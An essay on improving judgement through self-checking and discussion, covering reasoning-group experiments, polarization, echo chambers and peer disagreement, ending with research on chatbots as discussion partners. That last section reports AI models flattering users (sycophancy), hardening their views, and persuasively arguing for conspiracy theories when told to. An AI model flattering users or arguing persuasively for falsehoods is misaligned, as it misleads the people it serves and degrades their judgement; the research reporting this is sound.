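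A person can check her own judgement, without relying on an entirely separate mind, by using a method that her original error doesn't affect. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A viewer can measure each line with a ruler and find that they are equal. She reads the ruler with the same eyes, but the illusion doesn't affect how she reads the numbers, so the measurement can contradict her first impression.

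The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it. Likewise, people can revise any belief by relying on their other beliefs, which don't have to be perfect as long as enough of them are sound.

How sound an agent's judgements must be to correct its other judgements depends on how many mistakes it starts with. Suppose 20 of a woman's 100 beliefs about a subject are wrong. She re-examines them all, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and talks herself out of 5% of the right ones. She now has 12 mistakes, and if she continues at the same rates, the number will settle at about 8. If she instead corrects 30% of the wrong beliefs and abandons 10% of the right ones, she will have 22 mistakes after the first round and eventually 25. Re-examining its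 beliefs can therefore leave a flawed agent with either fewer mistakes or more.

The example also assumes she takes a fresh look each time, but she will tend to miss the same mistakes again, for the same reason a person's second guess resembles their first. Both versions of the process may also feel like progress to her, since in each round she fixes what look like errors. To learn which one she is in, she needs some beliefs she can test in other ways, such as by making predictions with clear results or asking people who don't share her weaknesses.

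People can also decide in advance what to do when they can't trust their own judgement. Some pilots train in chambers that simulate high altitude to learn to recognise their own symptoms of hypoxia. Emergency checklists tell airline crews to put on oxygen masks before they try to work out what has gone wrong, because a lack of oxygen would impair their reasoning. A customer can decide before visiting a showroom to sleep on any offer. But such a rule depends on the judgement of the person who made it. A new member of a cult, for example, may resolve just as firmly to pray whenever doubts arise.

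## Discussing ideas with chosen others

Discussion is a promising way to improve one's judgement, because people often notice mistakes that someone else has repeatedly missed. An outsider would quickly see what is wrong with the new member's rule, but the new member's daily discussions are with the rest of the cult.

### Judging other people's arguments

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that people reason mainly in order to argue, which includes judging the arguments they hear. Their case runs roughly as follows:

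1. People learn a lot from one another, but speakers sometimes have reasons to mislead.
2. Listeners therefore doubt speakers they don't fully trust, and miss some true information.
3. A speaker can overcome this doubt by giving reasons that the listener can check.
4. Speakers want to convince, so they look for reasons on their own side. They can start with weak ones, because a listener who isn't satisfied will object.
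5. Listeners lose if they accept bad arguments, and also if they reject good ones, so they need to judge carefully.

If this is right, people should be one-sided and rather lazy when they come up with arguments, but more demanding and accurate when they judge someone else's.

In a 2016 study, Emmanuel Trouche and his colleagues had people solve reasoning problems, explain their answers, and then judge explanations that supposedly came from other participants. One of these was actually the person's own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it was wrong, so they had become better at telling good arguments from bad ones as well as more critical.

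In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, Evans (2011) accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but thinks people then came to use it for private reflection and decisions. Either way, the value of discussion depends on whether listeners judge arguments better than the people who make them, and they don't always. In the 1979 experiment on the death penalty, people judged other people's research and still found fault mainly with the study they disliked.

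### Groups that find the right answer

In the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

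According to *Reasoning as a social competence*, only about 10% of people working alone solve the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. When David Moshman and Molly Geil had students discuss it in small groups in 1998, 70 to 80% solved it. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu later found that 9% solved it alone and 50% in groups.

*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) used another puzzle to test whether the groups just followed whoever sounded most certain. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married.

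Each participant read one printed argument against their answer, written by an earlier participant. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched, and those who had been surest of it were as likely to switch as the rest. None of the 19 people with the right answer switched. Trouche and colleagues then changed the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, and only 1 person in 26 was persuaded by it.

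They also gave the original puzzle to 98 Swiss students, first alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the groups they analysed, at least one member had already solved it. All 11 groups adopted the right answer, even though in four the most confident member had been wrong. Three other groups worked it out together after every member had got it wrong alone. Some of this understanding lasted, since 39% of the students then solved two similar puzzles alone.

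A pair can still follow its more confident member to a wrong answer. In an earlier experiment, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted that member's answer.

Most questions, unlike puzzles, don't have an answer that one person can prove to another. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people in an auditorium to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The audience wrote down their guesses, then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on each of four answers. Afterwards everyone guessed again alone.

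The average of four groups' answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. Individuals' second guesses also improved, by 31% on average, but hardly at all on questions they hadn't discussed. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory, participants said they had reached agreement mainly by sharing arguments.

But one group's answer was no better than the average of five separate first guesses. Discussion brought the members of each group closer together and moved different groups further apart, so the benefit came from averaging across groups that had never spoken to one another. Averaging the answers of people from separate groups gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of answers from a few groups. Someone who wants several opinions may therefore do better to ask two separate circles of friends than to bring everyone together.

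### Groups that grow more extreme

Discussion worked very differently in a study of 63 people in Colorado, reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007). People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and people from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, met in separate groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three subjects, the Boulder groups moved further left and the Colorado Springs groups moved further right. Members of each group also ended up agreeing more with one another.

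Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, had already described how discussion tends to move a group further in the direction its members leaned before they started. This happens partly because people who lean the same way mostly know arguments for the same side, and partly because they want the others to think well of them. Wanting approval can't be the whole explanation in Colorado, because people's anonymous answers also became more extreme.

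Becoming more extreme is sometimes correct. Suppose five people each have an independent piece of evidence that makes a claim 60% likely, starting from even odds. When they share their evidence, they should multiply their five odds of 3 to 2, which makes the claim about 88% likely. But if all five read the same article, they have only one piece of evidence and should stay at 60%. People who hear a friend repeat the article's conclusion can easily mistake it for independent support. In Colorado, the two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions, so on any question with a right answer, at least one city moved away from it.

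A more varied group can have the opposite effect. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes a 2019 event that brought 523 Americans to Dallas to discuss immigration, health care and other divisive subjects. They received balanced briefing papers, talked in small moderated groups, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. James Fishkin and the other organisers reported that Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. This doesn't prove that they moved towards the truth either, and the event differed from the Colorado one in several ways, so we can't tell how much the mixture of views mattered.

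Groups needed much less variety to solve the card puzzle. One student who understood it could convince four others who all held the same wrong view, because they could check the argument for themselves. People in the auditorium had no such proof, but their guesses were scattered and they knew different things. In Colorado, the group members shared a political outlook and probably many of their sources, and nobody in the room could settle the questions.

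A mixed group can still share a weakness. For example, liberals and conservatives may all mistake a fluent speaker for a knowledgeable one. When nobody can prove the answer, it matters most that people's errors are independent. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, ten partners whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones (10 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.5). A thousand such partners are equivalent to just under two, while three partners with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 2.5.

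### The trouble with choosing

People have to choose their discussion partners using the same judgement they hope to improve. Suppose a woman compares two possible advisers on nutrition by asking them yes-or-no questions and seeing how often they agree with her. One adviser is right 80% of the time and the other guesses. If she is right 60% of the time, the good adviser will agree with her on 56% of the questions and the guesser on 50%, so she will slowly learn to prefer the good one. But if advertisers have misled her and she is right only 40% of the time, the good adviser will agree with her on 44%, and she will prefer the guesser. She will prefer a third adviser to both if the same advertisements have misled him, because he will share her mistakes and agree with her more often.

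People do seem to choose this way, even when they say they want variety. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes an experiment by Jack Soll and his colleagues in which people imagined hiring four consultants to predict the value of a company they owned. Those who saw only the consultants' specialities preferred a varied group, but those who saw only the predictions put more trust in consultants who agreed with one another, although varied groups naturally disagree more.

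People who discuss ideas with everyone don't have to choose whom to talk to, but they expose themselves to salesmen, recruiters and propagandists, who get more practice at persuading than most people get at resisting. They can now also meet AI persuaders, which have outperformed even expert debaters. People have good reason to shut out some of these persuaders, but they risk also shutting out those who could correct them.

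In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. People in a bubble don't hear the other side, perhaps because all their friends read the same newspaper. They can get out by reading a different one. An echo chamber is a group whose members learn to distrust outsiders, so they may hear the other side every day and dismiss it. More opposing arguments can make things worse, as they do with cult members who have been warned about outsiders.

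Nguyen thinks that to leave an echo chamber, someone would have to set aside their beliefs about whom to trust and give every source the same initial hearing. Hardly anyone does this as a deliberate exercise. Nguyen's example of someone who left is Derek Black, whose family raised Black to be a white nationalist leader. At university, a Jewish student invited Black to regular Friday dinners, and Black came to trust the people there before giving up the ideology. But friendship isn't a safe test of whom to trust, since cults also recruit people by being kind to them.

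### Track record, independence and openness

A record of correct predictions is better evidence of someone's judgement, because it doesn't depend on whether one likes them or agrees with them. But the best record in a group is often partly luck. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists in a newspaper's survey for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, Sohn ranked 34th for predicting growth and 32nd for inflation.

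Mannes and colleagues recommend averaging the judgements of the three to six people with the best records. They tested this on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 economic forecasts. Small groups chosen this way consistently did better than the person with the best record, and at least as well as the whole panel. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business summarises later work on economists, in which the ten best recent forecasters also beat the full crowd, and adding more people made the average worse. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) reports that small, elite crowds beat larger ones in a forecasting competition.

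Many people underestimate how much averaging estimates can reduce error. Mannes and colleagues described five forecasters whose typical errors ranged from 10 to 50 and asked 96 adults how large the error would be if the five forecasts were averaged. Most said 30, as if errors in opposite directions never cancelled out. Mercier and Sperber (2019) argue that people also consistently underestimate the benefits of discussion.

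Choosing people only by past accuracy can also produce a group who make the same mistakes. Suppose an investor has one good adviser, whose errors have a variance of 1, and wants a second. If an equally good adviser from the same firm makes errors that correlate at 0.8 with the first one's, averaging their estimates gives an error variance of 0.9. A much less accurate adviser, whose errors have a variance of 2 but are uncorrelated with the first one's, would be more useful, because averaging would then reduce the variance to 0.75.

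In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Eva Chen propose a way to reward both skill and independence. They measure how much each person contributes to the group's accuracy, then leave out those who make it worse. When 1,233 people forecast almost 200 events, a weighted average of the positive contributors' forecasts was more accurate than a simple average of everyone's.

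The way a person asks for advice can also make the adviser's answer less independent. In another experiment from Soll's group, 40% of people seeking a second opinion on the height of a building chose a question that revealed their own estimate. Among those who wanted to seem competent, three quarters revealed it. Soll suggests telling the adviser that you have an answer in mind but would like to hear theirs first.

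None of this helps much with ethics or ancient history, where nobody has a long record of checked answers. Another approach is to look for people who can say what would change their minds. Double Crux, the two-person technique from which the Center for Applied Rationality developed its internal version, turns this into a procedure:

1. Each person lists their cruxes, the claims on which their view depends.
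2. They look for a claim that is on both lists and that they disagree about.
3. They work out how they could check it.
4. They check it, or repeat the process to find out why they disagree about it.

Suppose the woman who promised to keep her father out of a care home is arguing with her brother, who wants to move him. She admits she would agree to the move if nobody could be with their father at night, and her brother admits he would drop the idea if somebody could. She thinks they can find an affordable night carer and he doesn't, so they can phone some agencies in the morning to find out, instead of spending all evening arguing about promises and duty.

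There seems to be no published controlled trial of Double Crux. The method also suits some beliefs better than others. A historian may have thirty small reasons for a view, none of which would change her mind alone, so being unable to name a crux doesn't make her stubborn. A cult recruiter can easily name one, by promising to leave if anyone proves that the leader is lying, and then reject every proof. So it's better to choose discussion partners who have changed their minds when an answer went against them.

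### When an equal disagrees

Once someone has found a good partner, they have to decide how much to change their mind when the partner disagrees. Philosophers often start with an example from Christensen. Two friends work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally good at this in the past, and neither is tired or drunk.

Suppose each of them gets such sums right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 dinners, both will be right 81 times, each will be the only one right 9 times, and both will be wrong once. If their wrong answers never match, they disagree at 19 dinners, and each is right at 9 of those, or 47%. So when they disagree, each should go from 90% sure of their own answer to 47%, and they should both do the sum again.

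Elga defends a general version of this response, called the equal weight view. Under this view, if a person would have expected a friend to be as likely as them to be right in this kind of disagreement, they should give both opinions the same weight. Christensen adds an independence principle, which says that people should judge the other person's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning, just as the pilot short of oxygen couldn't rely on her own sum. Otherwise each friend could treat the other's different answer as proof that the other had made a mistake.

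Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose two detectives have the same file, and it makes the suspect 80% likely to be guilty. One reads it correctly, while the other misreads it and says 20%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly thinks the detective who read the file correctly should stay closer to 80%, because the file still supports that figure and the disagreement is only one more piece of evidence. He also points out that two people who misread a file in the same way don't become reasonable by agreeing.

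Kelly seems right that agreement can't turn bad reasoning into good reasoning. But his advice is hard to follow, because the detective who misread the file also thinks he read it correctly, so he would hold firm too.

The independence principle also has difficulties. If the second friend had said each person's share was $450, more than the whole bill, the first friend shouldn't have split the difference. Christensen can reply that the first friend knows he isn't joking or confused, but doesn't know this about the other. In moral and political disputes, it is less clear what evidence remains for judging the other person once the disputed reasoning is set aside. Elga imagines two people who disagree about abortion and most of the questions connected with it. Neither thinks the other is reliable on such matters, so neither regards the other as an equal, and the equal weight view doesn't require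 them to compromise.

Elga's answer explains how people can keep firm political opinions, but members of an echo chamber can use it too. They disagree with outsiders about nearly everything, so they conclude that outsiders are unreliable. Another problem is that able philosophers reject the equal weight view, so by its own standard its supporters should be less sure of it.

*Peer Idealization and Internal Examples in the Epistemology of Disagreement* (Kenyon, 2020) criticises this debate for relying on a highly idealised notion of equals, which makes it easy to overlook the ordinary ways colleagues go wrong. Real partners nearly always differ in what they know and where they are weak. Two people can compare their records on questions that have since had clear answers to decide how much weight each person's judgement deserves. They should still pay attention when someone with a slightly worse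 record disagrees, just as the investor benefits from a worse adviser who makes different mistakes.

### Agreeing with unreliable people

*The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company* (Blanchard, 2020) argues that agreeing with certain people can also be a reason for doubt. Suppose a man thinks that refugees commit more crime than other people, and then notices that white nationalists think so too. Their agreement may be a sign that his belief is false, or that he acquired it in the same faulty way they did.

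Piovarchy, in *How I learned to stop worrying and ignore unwelcome epistemic company*, replies that sharing a view with unwelcome company is rarely evidence against it. People who know nothing about a subject get about half of all yes-or-no questions on it right. If someone got nearly all of them wrong, one could learn the truth by believing the opposite, but a person would have to follow the evidence closely to be wrong so consistently. If white nationalists would hold their view of refugees whatever the crime figures were, then their holding it has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it isn't evidence either way. The man who shares their view should look at the figures instead. The blog post *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence* makes the same point, that faulty reasoning doesn't reliably lead to the opposite of the truth.

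Piovarchy allows some exceptions. A person who believes that none of their friends like them, and who knows that depression often causes this belief, has reason to check whether they are depressed, because many people who share the belief are. The man should likewise ask whether he has been getting his news from the same places as the white nationalists. Piovarchy suggests that sharing a belief with unwelcome company often seems worrying because many reliable people reject the belief, and that their disagreement would be a reason for doubt even if no white nationalist had considered the question.

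People who avoid every opinion that the wrong sort of person holds are letting that person decide what they believe. This can also affect whom they choose to discuss ideas with, because they may start to treat anyone who shares such an opinion as the wrong sort, and then have nobody left to tell them if it is true.

### Chatbots as discussion partners

An AI chatbot is available at any hour, can discuss most subjects and doesn't tire. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the experiment that first led many researchers to take chatbots seriously as a way to correct false beliefs. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then answered those reasons in a short conversation. On average, belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the fall lasted at least two months.

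The result supports Mercier and Sperber's view that people respond to good arguments, even on subjects where they seem immovable. In a 2025 follow-up, Esther Boissin and her colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert, and these conversations worked about as well as the others. So the arguments seem to have mattered more than who was supposedly making them.

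But Costello and Pennycook had chosen the side the AI would argue for. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues reported experiments in which 2,724 Americans talked with GPT-4o, a later model, about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When told to argue for the theory, the AI raised belief about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. People also rated the AI more highly when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, so true arguments had an advantage only when the AI was told not to use false ones.

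Most people who discuss their ideas with a chatbot haven't asked it to argue for or against anything, and it may simply agree with them. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Later that year, Myra Cheng and her colleagues found that 11 AI models approved of what users had done about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI trusted it more, became more convinced that they were in the right, and were less willing to make peace.

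Steve Rathje and his colleagues found a similar effect in politics in three experiments with 3,285 people. After a short talk with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them, like the groups in Colorado. A chatbot that disagreed had the opposite effect. Yet people thought the agreeable chatbot was unbiased and the disagreeable one was very biased, and they preferred talking to the agreeable one. A partner that repeats whatever a person believes also repeats that person's mistakes, so its agreement is no evidence that the belief is right, even if the partner knows a lot.

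One way around this is to have AI argue both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Some then read a debate in which two copies of an AI model each defended one statement, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Others questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which was true in about half of cases, and their accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of their improvement may be luck, and they finished only 9 points ahead of the others.

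Discussing the debate with other people afterwards did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Carro and colleagues did better by combining the answers people gave separately after reading the debate, with more weight on the more confident answers. With this weighting, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

They also ran the experiment with panels of AI models instead of people, after instructing some of the models to hold a false belief about the technology. When all seven members of a panel were copies of one model, outvoted members gave up a right answer 17% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 9% of the time. When the panels mixed models from different companies and gave them different personalities, outvoted members gave up a right answer 11% of the time and corrected a wrong one 28% of the time. Discussion improved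 the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%, while the identical panels' accuracy fell from 51% to 48%.
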